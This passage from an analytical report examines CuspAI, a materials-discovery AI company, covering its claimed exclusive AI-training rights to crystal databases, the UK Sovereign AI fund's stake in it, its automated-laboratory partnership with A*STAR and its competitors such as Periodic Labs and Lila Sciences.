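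Crystal databases can't replace the calculations, because diffraction gives the positions of atoms but not energies or forces, so nobody could train a potential like UMA on the CSD alone. The databases are probably most useful to CuspAI for generating structures and for judging whether a chemist could make them, a step the company has said very little about.

### What "exclusive" could mean

FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026) appeared the day after the launch and describes the ICSD as "one of the scientific data sources" for the Foundry and one of CuspAI's key sources of experimental data. On CuspAI's website, CCDC's executive director, Suzanna Ward, wrote that her organisation was "pleased to be a data partner". Andreas Schwartz, listed there as the ICSD's chief executive, said he was proud to supply a solid data foundation.

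None of this contradicts CuspAI, since a supplier has little reason to advertise that it is turning other customers away. But CuspAI has not published the contracts or said who is excluded, from which uses, or for how long.

In English copyright law, an exclusive licence excludes everyone but the licensee, even the owner. CCDC's standard terms suggest that it has agreed to something narrower. They prohibit customers from processing its data with any AI system "not made available by CCDC", which would allow CCDC to offer its own AI systems. CCDC also tells customers who want to train a model that they need "a separate licence expressly agreed in writing". It would be odd to offer this if CCDC had promised never to grant such a licence, although the wording may be older than the deal with CuspAI.

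CuspAI may instead be the only company in its field, or in any field, that can train on the data, perhaps for a fixed number of years. A press release could call any of these rights "exclusive", but their value would differ greatly. If the right covers only materials discovery, a drug company could still train on the CSD. If it lasts two years, it would only delay competitors.

Exclusivity also can't undo any training that others have already done on the CSD. In March 2025, CCDC told customers in *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?* that a full paid licence covered "the training of algorithms and models". An older template, CCDC's *Licence and Support Agreement*, allowed use for "any and all scientific research purposes" and did not mention AI. By August 2026, the standard terms prohibited training without a separate agreement.

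CCDC does not appear to have explained the change or linked it to CuspAI. The deal may have prompted the change, or CCDC may have become worried about AI first and then looked for a company that would pay. New terms apply to existing customers only when they renew, normally once a year, so some may still be able to train models under the old terms.

Two other standard clauses would matter to CuspAI if its own contract contains them. One bars a customer from showing the data to a partner's employees unless the partner has its own licence, which would limit what CuspAI could share with Foundry members. The other lets CCDC end the licence immediately if the customer comes under new control, and gives the customer 14 days to delete the data, so a company that bought CuspAI could lose access to it. CCDC's *Licence and Support Agreements* notes that individual agreements may differ, and CuspAI's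 almost certainly does.

### What everyone else may do

Anyone can view and download single structures from both databases for free, but not systematically or with a program. Searching or analysing a whole database requires a subscription. The table shows how the rules for CSD subscribers have changed.

| Use of the CSD | Paid licence, March 2025 | Standard terms, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search the data and use them in calculations | Yes | Yes, with limits on AI |
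| Train a model for internal use | Yes | Only with a separate agreement |
| Build an index that an AI tool can search | Not mentioned | Only with a separate agreement |
| Process structures temporarily with an AI tool | Not mentioned | Yes, if nobody uses them for training and other conditions are met |
| Share a trained model with outsiders | Ask CCDC | Only with a separate agreement |
| Share original data in bulk | No | Only with CCDC's consent; a paper may include data from up to 100 entries |

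The newer rules apply to universities as well as companies, and they define an AI system as almost any software that uses machine learning. A doctoral student who wants to train a small neural network to predict melting points from CSD structures needs CCDC's written agreement. Even simulating a CSD structure with UMA seems to count as using an AI system, though the student could do so under the exception for temporary use by meeting its conditions on access and storage.

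At least in March 2025, CCDC offered one useful part of the CSD, its collection of MOFs, on more open terms. A Creative Commons licence allowed non-commercial research, while companies had to pay. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so researchers who obtained the collection on those terms can keep using it.

European Union law also gives research organisations a right to mine databases they can lawfully access, and a contract cannot remove it. How far that right covers training a generative model is still debated.

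A customer's right to train AI on the ICSD depends on its contract with FIZ Karlsruhe. For example, the 2023 to 2025 terms for Germany's Max Planck institutes gave them a non-exclusive right to use the database, according to FIZ Karlsruhe. Such a right can exist alongside an exclusive right to train AI.

### The interests on each side

No crystallographer outside the two organisations appears to have commented publicly on the deal. The trade press has mostly repeated CuspAI's description. SCI's *CuspAI's ‘AI Materials Foundry’ aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck*, for instance, states the claim of exclusive rights in nearly the same words as the release.

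CCDC and FIZ Karlsruhe have a clear reason to sell training rights, since the fees could make up for lost subscriptions or keep prices down for universities. Subscriptions pay for their free services, including deposit and long-term storage. If a model learns most of what is useful in a database, some customers may pay for the model and cancel their subscriptions, a risk that CCDC's terms call "erosion" of the data's value. Nobody has disclosed what CuspAI pays.

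The researchers who measured the structures have different interests. *The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre*, published by PSDI, a British project to improve access to research data, notes that scientists now deposit most CSD structures directly with CCDC. They receive no payment, and public grants funded much of the work. CuspAI already has permission to train a model on the CSD, but a chemist who contributed 50 structures may need to request it under the standard terms.

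CCDC could fairly reply that each of those 50 structures remains free to download, and that checking and organising 1.4 million structures costs money. Its position would be harder to defend if it refused to let academics train models, or charged them commercial prices. There is no public sign that it has done either.

### Errors in the data

The databases are among the most carefully checked in chemistry, but they contain mistakes. In 2022 a study described a prolific paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent research papers. CCDC linked 992 structures in the CSD to the papers named in the study and attached a warning to each. After a review with one journal, CCDC reported no current concerns about 39 of them. As journals retracted papers, CCDC retracted the matching entries.

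The 992 structures are about one in 1,400 of those in the CSD, too few to do much harm to a model trained on all of it. They could do more harm in a search for a particular kind of material, if many of them resemble it. A company training on the data can easily remove the known cases, but not any that are still undetected.

Old entries can also mislead software. *A century of structures* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) checked 464 ICSD structures from 1913 to 1929 and found the great majority sound, largely because early crystallographers worked on simple crystals. A few were badly wrong. One gives beryllium oxide the structure of table salt, with six oxygen neighbours around each beryllium atom instead of the actual four. The ICSD records the correction, but in a comments field that automated searches generally miss. Reeves-McLaren proposes six machine-readable warnings that would leave the historical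 entries unchanged.

Duplicates are harder to classify as errors. The magazine C&EN reported a claim that duplicate structures were "flooding databases". *Duplicate dilemma*, a response by Johnson, Bruno and colleagues at the CCDC, uses the compound ROY as an example. The CSD has more than 90 determinations of ROY, which is known for crystallising in many forms. Repeated measurements of the same form, for example at different temperatures, can also be useful.

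For training, though, near-copies need careful handling. A model trained on 90 entries for one compound and one for another will tend to learn more about the first. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set, the model will look more accurate than it is.

The ICSD also includes more than 35,000 theoretical structures from published papers (FIZ Karlsruhe, 2026), roughly a tenth of the total. CuspAI would have to filter these out to get the benefit of measured data.

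### What the databases leave out

A larger problem for CuspAI is that the databases omit failed syntheses, because these produce no crystal to measure. If chemists make one MOF and fail to make ten similar ones, the databases include only the first. A model trained only on successes can't easily distinguish compounds that are impossible to make from those nobody has tried to make.

Most entries also lack the properties customers care about. A typical CSD entry for a MOF gives the positions of its atoms, but not how much carbon dioxide the MOF absorbs from damp air, how many cycles it survives or what a tonne would cost. An ICSD entry for a metal doesn't describe how well the metal conducts in a wire 5 nanometres wide.

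Some materials have no crystal structure to record. The rubber in tyres and the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking are largely disordered, so the CSD and the ICSD are of limited use to Goodyear, JSR and Fujifilm for those products.

The licence from Wiley could fill some of these gaps, because journal articles often report recipes and measured properties. On CuspAI's website, Wiley's chief AI officer, Armughan Rafat, called Wiley's literature a "foundational layer" for discoveries. But articles rarely report failures in detail, and software that extracts numbers from text can attach them to the wrong sample or unit. CuspAI has not said which journals it can use or whether it may train models on them.

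CuspAI does not claim that the Wiley licence is exclusive, and competitors can buy similar material. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *AI and TDM applications* offers its journals, books and chemistry databases for training AI models. Universities often have narrower rights. The University of Fribourg's *Restrictions on the use of electronic resources with artificial intelligence tools* allows researchers at the Swiss university to train models on Wiley's open-access articles that carry the most permissive licence, but to use subscription articles only with AI tools that don't learn from them.

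### Open alternatives

A competitor without CuspAI's rights can still get plenty of data. The Crystallography Open Database, a volunteer project, offers about half a million measured structures with no restrictions on use. It overlaps heavily with the CSD and the ICSD but is less than a third of their combined size, and its editors add less chemical information than theirs do.

The 2025 MOF dataset that CuspAI helped Meta and Georgia Tech make is open to everyone. Correcting faulty MOF files used to require experts, but if AI agents like those in *LitMOF* make it easy, CCDC's editing will be less of an advantage. Combining open collections is also getting easier. NCCR MARVEL's *International collaboration lays the foundation for future AI for materials* (2024) describes OPTIMADE, a standard that an international group extended in 2024, which lets one program search many databases in the same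 way.

CuspAI's exclusive rights are probably worth less for inorganic materials, including those for chips, than for MOFs. The ICSD has long exchanged data with the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, two free collections of DFT calculations. Researchers at both take measured ICSD structures as starting points and publish the relaxed versions. A competitor can train on these relaxed structures. The Materials Project also marks which of its compounds match an experimental entry, so the competitor can learn, without using the ICSD, which ones have been made.

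## 2025 to 2026: why the UK government bought a stake

In July 2026 the British government bought a stake in CuspAI through Sovereign AI, a state venture capital fund it had launched three months earlier. The fund has not said how much it paid. An investment of the fund's usual size would have bought at most about half a per cent of the company. That is far too little to control the company, so the purchase makes sense only if the government gets something else from it.

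### The strategy that named CuspAI

In November 2025, eight months before the funding round, the government published its *AI for Science Strategy*, which set aside up to £137 million for work in five fields, including materials science. Ministers listed CuspAI with three other British startups, Latent Labs, DaltonTx and Orbital, and wrote that they "could be a profound source of UK influence and economic growth". They also said that the Sovereign AI Unit, the team that now runs the fund, would give priority to AI for science.

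The strategy's reasoning is based partly on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive to which researchers had submitted 172,816 measured structures by 2020. Ministers argued that materials science has no AlphaFold because it has no equivalent archive. This is only partly right, because the Cambridge Structural Database is older and holds several times as many structures. However, its use for training AI is restricted, and it lacks records of failed syntheses and most performance data.

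The government planned to fill some of these gaps. It promised three to five pilot projects to collect negative results and other unpublished data. It also promised to expand its work with the Henry Royce Institute on materials data that AI models can use. CuspAI's competitors would benefit from such data too. The later investment also fits poorly with the plan, because ministers cited an open archive as the model and then bought a stake in a company that claims exclusive rights to train AI on two restricted archives.

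### Time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, with 5,444 Nvidia chips. Shortly before it was fully running, the government invited researchers to apply for time on it. The invitation, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025), lists materials discovery among four priority areas. One award went to Gábor Csányi's group in Cambridge for MACE, the machine-learned potential that CuspAI later used in one of its speed tests of kUPS.

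It is less clear whether CuspAI has used the machine itself. The strategy does not mention any such use, and CuspAI was not among the six startups that received computing time when the fund launched. It may have benefited indirectly, since kUPS can run MACE.

The fund now offers each startup up to a million GPU hours, equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for nearly eight days. That would be enough to map the pores of at least half a million MOFs with the method Bui and colleagues used. At an assumed price of £2 an hour, it would be worth about £2 million, which would help a company with a few million pounds in the bank much more than one that has just raised $450 million.

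The hours are also scarce. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Sovereign AI reported more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million GPU hours, equal to about 17 months of the entire machine's capacity. In June the fund doubled the time available to startups, but any hours that went to CuspAI would still be unavailable to a poorer company.

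### How the fund works

The government launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. James Wise chairs it. Suzanne Ashman, previously a general partner at the venture capital firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, became its managing partner in May, according to Sovereign AI (2026). Joséphine Kant, its head of ventures in July, said of the CuspAI deal that the fund's job was to ensure that such companies "can scale from here, not despite being in the UK, but because of it".

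Sovereign AI says in *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) that it makes early-stage investments of up to £10 million, on market terms and alongside private investors. It has "delegated authority", which presumably means that its staff can approve a deal without asking ministers each time. The front page of its website gives a range of £1 million to £10 million, but the site's description for search engines gives an upper limit of £20 million.

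Sovereign AI looks for companies in five fields, and its *Backing British AI Startups* puts materials design under one of them, "scientific discovery". The fund has published fuller criteria for awarding computing time than for buying shares. Applicants for computing time must have strategic relevance to Britain, a plausible way to grow, good research and a real need for the time.

Besides money and computing time, the fund offers three kinds of help:

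- **Visas:** The government decides applications within one working day and pays for the first ten researchers a company brings in. For CuspAI, which recruits specialists from a small international pool, the speed is probably worth more than the fees.
- **Government contracts:** Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a scheme worth up to £100 million, in which public bodies buy new AI systems and the suppliers keep their intellectual property. The plan reported in Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* was for contracts of up to £5 million, lasting one to two years. The first four challenges concern the health service, defence, efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents, so CuspAI has little to sell here yet.
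- **Shared research assets:** The fund pays for datasets and automated laboratories that several companies can use. The *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* could spend up to £160 million over four years, subject to approval. This suits CuspAI much better, since laboratory results are what its software most lacks.

It is unclear how much of the £500 million is available for buying shares. The launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, mentions a £282 million offer of research and development support but does not make clear whether this is part of the £500 million. If it is, the fund began with about £218 million for investments.

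### What it has bought

The table lists the equity investments that the government has announced by name in the releases on Callosum, CuspAI and the four later companies.

| Company | What it does | Announced (2026) | Size of the round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that makes different kinds of chip work together | April | Not given | Not given |
| CuspAI | AI for designing materials | July | $450 million | $2.6 billion |
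| OLIX | Chips for running AI models | July | Nine figures | Over $1 billion |
| Potential Sciences | Quantum chemistry software, mainly for drug design | November | Eight figures | Not given |
| Fractile | Chips for running AI models | November | Over £500 million | Over £5 billion |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing military AI | November | $70 million | $450 million |

The list is missing at least two companies, because Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes OLIX as the fifth to receive equity, without naming the other four. The fund may have invested in one of the missing companies at its launch, when Verdict reported that it had begun with two direct investments. With the three from November, the total is at least eight.

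Six more companies received computing time in April: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. In return, some of them gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments, which lets it invest before others if they later raise money. The public could therefore gain a share in companies that public computers helped to build.

Sovereign AI says it usually invests early, where its backing can have "an outsized impact on a startup's trajectory". CuspAI does not fit that description very well, because it was on its third announced round and already worth billions. But it is fairly typical of the fund's investments, since three of the six companies in the table were worth more than $1 billion when the government's investment became public. Potential Sciences, which also works on computational chemistry, is much closer to the stated aim. The government gave it money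 and computing time in what its founder, Hatem Helal, called a seed round, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

### How large the CuspAI stake might be

The fund does not comment on the amounts it invests, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026), but the fund's published investment range allows an estimate. The table assumes that the round was £334 million and that the $2.6 billion valuation is post-money.

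| If the fund invested | Share of the round | Share of CuspAI |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| £5 million | 1.5% | 0.26% |
| £10 million | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| £20 million | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The fund may have made an exception and invested more in Fractile, but the reported figure is hard to believe. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, a summary of a Telegraph report, put the fund's investment at hundreds of millions of pounds, which was probably the size of the whole round. The round was worth a little over £500 million and also included the state-owned British Business Bank and several private investors, among them CapitalG and Lightspeed.

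CuspAI's share filings may eventually give the true figure, if the fund holds its shares under its own name.

### The case for buying in

At the launch, ministers argued that backing companies early would keep "expertise, decision making and economic value at home" and make Britain less dependent on a few large foreign technology companies. Sovereign AI wants Britain to concentrate on fields where a British company could become indispensable to everyone else. It calls this a "sovereign edge", as opposed to a "sovereign wall", which would mean building everything in Britain. It counts DeepMind and the chip designer Arm among Britain's successes, but complains that companies have too often had to raise money abroad. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm two years later.

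The government hopes that chipmakers in America, Japan and South Korea will come to rely on materials CuspAI designs in Cambridge. That would give Britain some influence over a supply chain in which it manufactures very little. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the same argument about OLIX: "Countries that build chips will build leverage." The fund argues more generally on its website that companies making the tools of science "gain lasting influence over how discoveries are made and commercialised".

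That influence is still hypothetical, since CuspAI has not named any candidate material for chips. None of the 16 firms in the Foundry that make chips, chipmaking machines or materials for chips and screens is British, so any new material would probably be produced outside the UK. If the customer also owns the rights, its country would gain most of the influence. The government therefore has one more reason than CuspAI's private investors to care who owns the materials.

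The investment also has a plainer financial case. If CuspAI reached the $80 billion valuation used earlier to illustrate a success, a £10 million stake would be worth about £300 million before dilution by later rounds, enough to cover the losses on many failed investments.

### The objections

A stake of half a per cent gives a shareholder almost no say in how a company is run. Two American firms led the round and negotiated the terms. Sovereign AI's July statement did not mention a board seat, a veto or any promise by CuspAI to stay in Britain, though a private agreement may include such terms. Small shareholders often can't refuse a takeover, because startup investors' agreements commonly let a large majority force the rest to sell.

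A larger stake of 10 per cent in CuspAI would have cost about £193 million, nearly two-fifths of the original fund. The government also has a stronger tool than a stake for stopping a takeover. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a purchase that threatens national security, or attach conditions to it, even if the government owns no shares in the company. Buyers of companies in sensitive fields, including AI and advanced materials, may have to notify the government first.

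The Act is much less useful against a gradual move. CuspAI could hire most of its new researchers in California and remain a British company on paper. It would also pass the fund's test, since the Cabinet Office calls a company "firmly anchored" in Britain if any of its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of its staff are there. Other definitions are stricter. *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (The Datatech Times, 2026) describes a report on Britain's sovereign AI companies in which only three of the ten most-funded clearly qualified.

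Visas, laboratories and data are more likely than the shareholding to affect where CuspAI grows, because they make it easier to do the work in Britain. But the government could offer them without buying shares, and it does so for some of them. For example, companies that receive only computing time or a research grant can also claim back visa costs if they meet the fund's criteria.

CuspAI may not have needed the fund's money. The round grew from about $400 million to $450 million between June and July, which suggests that it had enough willing investors. If the fund put in £10 million, CuspAI would very probably have raised the same total without it, or 3% less. The fund could instead have invested that £10 million in ten companies that had no other offers, at £1 million each.

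Sovereign AI can reply that the purchase was not a subsidy, because it paid the market price and received shares. A fund that bought only what private investors had turned down would also end up with a poor portfolio, because venture funds make most of their profits from a few big successes. These are good arguments for the purchase as an investment, but they do not show that public money made a difference to CuspAI, which is the fund's stated reason for investing early.

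Officials may also choose badly, either because they can't judge the science or because they like a good story. TNW called CuspAI "a useful poster child" for a government that wants to keep AI companies at home. To guard against bad choices, the fund hires people from venture capital and invests alongside private firms that risk their clients' money. This should prevent the government from overpaying on its own, but it gives no protection if all the investors overpay. The more closely the fund follows private investors, the less its own judgement adds. Results will not come soon, because the fund has been running for less than eight months and a new material typically takes about ten years to reach the market.

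### The Dutch state in the same round

Invest-NL, the Dutch state's investment company, also bought shares in July. It has been making such investments for longer and on a larger scale. Invest-NL (2026) reported that it had committed more than €1.5 billion in six years and attracted €4.1 billion of private investment alongside it. It makes some of its investments through a Deep Tech Fund, which it set up with the government in 2022 to invest with private partners. The fund has since grown to €610 million, according to IO+'s *Dutch Deep Tech Fund hits €610M to back future champions*.

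Invest-NL's reasons resemble the British ones. It cites digital resilience and the national interest, and Liz Duijves, a senior investment manager there, wants to connect CuspAI with "Dutch talent, knowledge institutions, and industrial applications". But Invest-NL is more specific about what it hopes to get, which is support for the team in Amsterdam. CuspAI already had a base there, in the Lab42 building, when Amsterdam Science Park (2025) described it as a "British-Dutch startup". The British and Dutch governments have thus both paid to anchor the company in their own country. They can both succeed if it grows enough, though they are competing for its hires.

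Invest-NL is also more open about money, at least in some cases. Invest-NL's *Axelera AI* lists investments of €15 million and €20 million in that Dutch chip company. The first was nearly a quarter of a round of just over €63 million, large enough to have made a difference. The same sums would have been about 4 to 5% of CuspAI's round. Invest-NL has not published the figure for CuspAI, but its disclosures about Axelera weaken any argument that a state investor has to keep such amounts secret. British taxpayers can't work out the fund's return without knowing the amounts it invests.

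### October to December 2026: more money and a leak

The fund has grown since it invested in CuspAI. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, John Healey, who had succeeded Rachel Reeves as chancellor, promised it another £60 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) gave the increase announced at the Budget as £140 million. That probably includes the £60 million, because press reports in December gave the fund's new size as £640 million. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the money was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The fund also gained a new field, "Physical and Industrial AI".

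The state's contribution was again undisclosed when the Sovereign AI Fund invested in Agon in November, together with the government's national security fund (Wraight, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*).

Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed* on 4 December that Ashman stands to profit personally if CuspAI does well. The government had mistakenly attached her private disclosures to its reply to a freedom of information request from the news site the Nerve. The disclosures list carried interest, a share of profits paid to a fund's managers, in 17 funds set up by her former employers. Using company filings, Williamson linked three of these funds to holdings in CuspAI and OLIX. Phoenix Court, the group that runs LocalGlobe and Latitude, first invested in CuspAI in 2024 and again in July 2026, two months after the announcement that Ashman was joining Sovereign AI.

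Sovereign AI had addressed conflicts of interest in general terms in May. *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says that Ashman takes no part in decisions that touch her financial interests, under arrangements agreed with the department's most senior civil servant. It also says that ministers had no role in her appointment, for which more than 60 people competed. The note does not name CuspAI or any other company.

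No public evidence suggests that Ashman took part in the CuspAI decision. The fund's money could have added little to the value of her interest, because investors had signed term sheets at a $2.6 billion valuation by mid-June and the fund's usual investment would have been a few per cent of the round at most. The harder problem is that outsiders can't tell whether the fund treated CuspAI like any other applicant, since it keeps the amount secret and does not appear to have said who approved the investment in her place.

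## August to December 2026: first projects and competitors

When CuspAI launched the Foundry, it named one project as already under way, a partnership with A\*STAR in Singapore. The partnership gives CuspAI regular access to a laboratory where machines make and test MOFs, which its first carbon-capture search seems to have lacked. By early December 2026, no results from any Foundry project appeared to be public. Some of CuspAI's competitors were spending heavily on their own automated laboratories.

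### Five years with A\*STAR

The partnership will last five years, according to A\*STAR, and will begin with semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics. It will also cover alloys and ceramics for extreme environments, and materials that control sound and light. CuspAI contributes its software, and A\*STAR's Institute of Materials Research and Engineering (IMRE) provides materials scientists and automated laboratories. The partners had begun searching for their first material by July, but neither has said what it is for.

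IMRE has what A\*STAR calls the first fully autonomous laboratory for MOFs in Southeast Asia. A laboratory that made and tested only five MOFs a day would pass the total from CuspAI's carbon-capture search in two days.

The MOF laboratory will be less useful for chips, because a new wiring metal has to work as a film a few nanometres thick. IMRE may soon have equipment for such films. PIC Magazine's *ATLANT 3D, A\*STAR team on AI materials hub* describes a plan by IMRE and ATLANT 3D, another Foundry member, for a Singapore centre that would develop materials for chips and for silicon photonics (chips that use light). So far they have signed only a memorandum of understanding, and CuspAI is not a party to it.

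The partners have set no public target for the number of materials, the success rate or the date of a first product. They have not disclosed a budget or said who will own the results. The closest to a target is Edwards's statement that materials designed for industrial customers can now go into synthesis and testing "within months, not years". The later stages would still take time. At the average pace that experts gave Scott and colleagues, a search begun in July 2026 would finish the design stage in early 2029 and development in early 2032, after the partnership has ended.

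CuspAI has also opened an office in Singapore to serve customers across the Asia-Pacific region. Singapore already had a stake in the company through Temasek, and some of the laboratory work is done there. British ministers want much the same for Britain.

### How an automated laboratory makes and tests a sample

The best-documented example is the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. After its software proposes a recipe, a robot weighs and mixes the starting powders and puts the mixture in a small heatproof cup. A robotic arm loads the cup into a furnace, where the powders react over several hours. Once the sample has cooled, the robots grind it and place it in an X-ray beam. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the one calculated for the target compound and estimates how much of the sample is the target compound.

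The A-Lab has three robotic arms and eight furnaces and runs around the clock, according to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023). It automates taking measurements, analysing them and deciding what to do next. Gerd Ceder, who leads the lab, said laboratory work had changed little in 70 years because people still had to do these tasks themselves.

In its 17-day run, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 samples a day, and made about two confirmed compounds a day. The pace is impressive for a laboratory of that size, but the test was narrow, because X-rays can show that a compound has formed but not whether it is useful. Measuring a property as well takes longer, and a durability test can take months regardless of the number of robots.

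MOFs need a different procedure. A chemist or robot usually dissolves a metal salt and the carbon-based links in a solvent, heats the mixture in a sealed vial until crystals form, and washes them. The solvent left in the pores must then be driven out, because it takes up space meant for carbon dioxide. Only then can the laboratory measure how much gas the MOF takes up at a series of pressures. Any remaining solvent could give the software misleading data, as trapped water might have done with COF-999. A\*STAR describes its laboratory as "high throughput" but doesn't say how many samples it handles a day.

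### News of the Foundry since the launch

CuspAI does not appear to have announced any new Foundry members or laboratories between August and early December. No papers, software releases or measurements from Foundry projects appear to be public either. In August, CuspAI's website carried statements from the founding partners but no results.

On 27 August TIME named Edwards one of the 100 most influential people in AI. TIME's *Chad Edwards* (2026) cited the Kemira project as evidence of what CuspAI can do. That project had reported its results two months before the Foundry existed. TIME wrote that the 20 materials "might be able to" remove PFAS from water, which was more careful than some of the launch coverage.

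It is too early to conclude much from the lack of results. The Kemira project took six months to produce computed designs, so a similar project that began in July would not produce designs until January 2027, and chemists would still have to make the materials. Chip companies may also keep their results secret. Edwards told Bloomberg, in the article carried by The Star, that 80% of CuspAI's research effort in 2026 would go into discovering materials, but some of that work may be outside the Foundry.

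### The competitors

The table compares CuspAI with five competitors. The valuations date from different months, and the one for Periodic Labs is more than a year old.

| Company | Money raised | Valuation | Laboratories | What it is looking for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | Over $650 million | $2.6 billion | Partners' | MOFs, chip materials, catalysts |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million seed round | $1 billion (reported) | Its own | Superconductors, magnets, heat shields |
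| Lila Sciences | $550 million by October 2025 | Over $1.3 billion; in talks at $8.5 billion in June 2026 | Its own | Discoveries in biology, chemistry and materials |
| Orbital Industries | $50 million in its latest round | Not disclosed | Its own | Products for data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Funded by Google | n/a | Outside partners' for GNoME; one of its own planned | Inorganic crystals |
| Prometheus | Not given | $41 billion | Not disclosed | AI for engineering design |

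**Periodic Labs** contrasts most directly with CuspAI. Liam Fedus and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk founded it in 2025. Fedus is a former head of research at OpenAI who helped create ChatGPT, and Çubuk had led materials research at Google DeepMind and worked on GNoME. The company's main goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. Superconductors carry current with no resistance, but the known ones need heavy cooling or enormous pressure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), which advised Periodic on its seed round, lists Nvidia and Jeff Bezos among the investors.

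Periodic's first laboratory makes materials much as the A-Lab does, by mixing and heating powders. *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026) explains that the founders chose this method because it is cheap to automate and can make many kinds of solid, including superconductors and magnets. Çubuk has compared the dexterity it requires to that of airport coffee robots. The method is much less suited to MOFs, which usually form in a solvent, or to the thin films in chips.

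**Lila Sciences** works on biology as well as materials, in automated laboratories it calls "AI Science Factories". Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) reported that Lila had raised $550 million in total. Eight months later, Lila was negotiating to raise about $2 billion more at a valuation of $8.5 billion before the new money, according to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*. The terms were not final in June, and it is unclear whether the deal closed. If it did, Lila is worth about four times as much as CuspAI.

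Lila Sciences says that its first facility has run hundreds of thousands of AI-directed experiments, and that its systems have led to thousands of discoveries. At the pace of the A-Lab, which makes new solids, 200,000 experiments would take 26 years. Most of Lila's experiments were therefore probably of a much quicker kind, such as biological tests that a robot can run by the hundred on one plastic plate. The total is weak evidence of how many new materials Lila has made, or of whether any is better than what people can already buy.

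**Orbital Industries**, called Orbital Materials until 2026, has raised less than CuspAI but is closer to the market. It has had its own laboratory since 2024. Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026) reports that the venture firm Plural led its latest round. According to Fortune (2026), Orbital has about 50 employees and plans to use the money to expand sales of its first two products, both for data centres. Its progress will be easier to judge than CuspAI's, because it can be measured by whether customers keep buying those products.

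**Google DeepMind** has published far more than any of the startups. It released GNoME's catalogue of crystals and supplied stability predictions that helped the A-Lab choose its targets. In December 2025 DeepMind said it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that it would soon begin work on discovering materials for AI. DeepMind can fund a laboratory from Google's profits and does not need a customer for each search, so it could give away results that CuspAI hopes to sell.

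**Prometheus**, the company Bezos launched and helps to run, is valued at nearly 16 times as much as CuspAI. Bloomberg listed it among the ventures that have attracted investors to AI for science, but its stated field is engineering design, so it could become a customer of CuspAI as easily as a rival. Bezos has also invested in Periodic, and Nvidia has invested in CuspAI, Periodic and Lila, so neither investor's money is a sign that they expect CuspAI to beat the others.

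The companies' funding is much easier to compare than their results. Periodic, Lila and Orbital do not appear to have published any materials results comparable to the A-Lab's list of successes and failures. CuspAI has not done so either, although Edwards has admitted that the company's carbon-capture MOFs fell short. The fullest laboratory records in the field still come from academic groups and large technology companies.

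Discovered Materials, a much smaller startup looking for chip materials, announced a $9 million seed round in August. Its benchmark produced more than 500 candidates that passed computer screening, but a grader that assesses recipes rated only one as plausible to attempt in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). A low grade may mean that the recipe was bad, not that the material is impossible to make. Either way, a chemist could not have started work on the other candidates, so the length of a candidate list may be a poor way to judge these companies.

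### Whether to own the laboratory

Periodic's founders think an AI company needs its own experiments because reasoning alone will not find a new material. Çubuk said in an interview quoted by The American Bazaar (2025) that human scientists "run many trial experiments before they find something incredible". Maini adds that most of the necessary data does not exist because nobody has run the experiments. A company with its own furnaces can record every failure and keep the data from its rivals. CuspAI has to negotiate with partners for results they may want to keep private.

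Speed is another reason for a company to own its laboratory. Suppose its own laboratory returns a batch of results every week, while a partner's takes two months because samples wait for a contract, a delivery and a free machine. The company could correct its model 52 times a year with its own laboratory, but only six times with the partner's. GNoME's steep improvement took six rounds of correction, although those rounds used calculations instead of experiments.

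A laboratory that owns its equipment still needs people who can interpret X-ray patterns. In the A-Lab dispute, experts disagreed about what the robots had made. This suggests that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led Periodic's seed round, goes too far in *Investing in Periodic Labs* when it argues that once a laboratory has made a material, "you know definitively whether you were right".

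CuspAI's main argument for working with partners is the range of work they can do. It told SCI that a breakthrough in its network can help many companies, without "the physical constraints of a single isolated laboratory". The argument is strong for a company with such varied customers. No single laboratory is equipped to grow MOFs, deposit ten-nanometre metal films and test catalysts, and a startup that built facilities for all three would have a lot of idle equipment. Partners such as imec also have chip-making facilities that would cost far more than CuspAI has raised.

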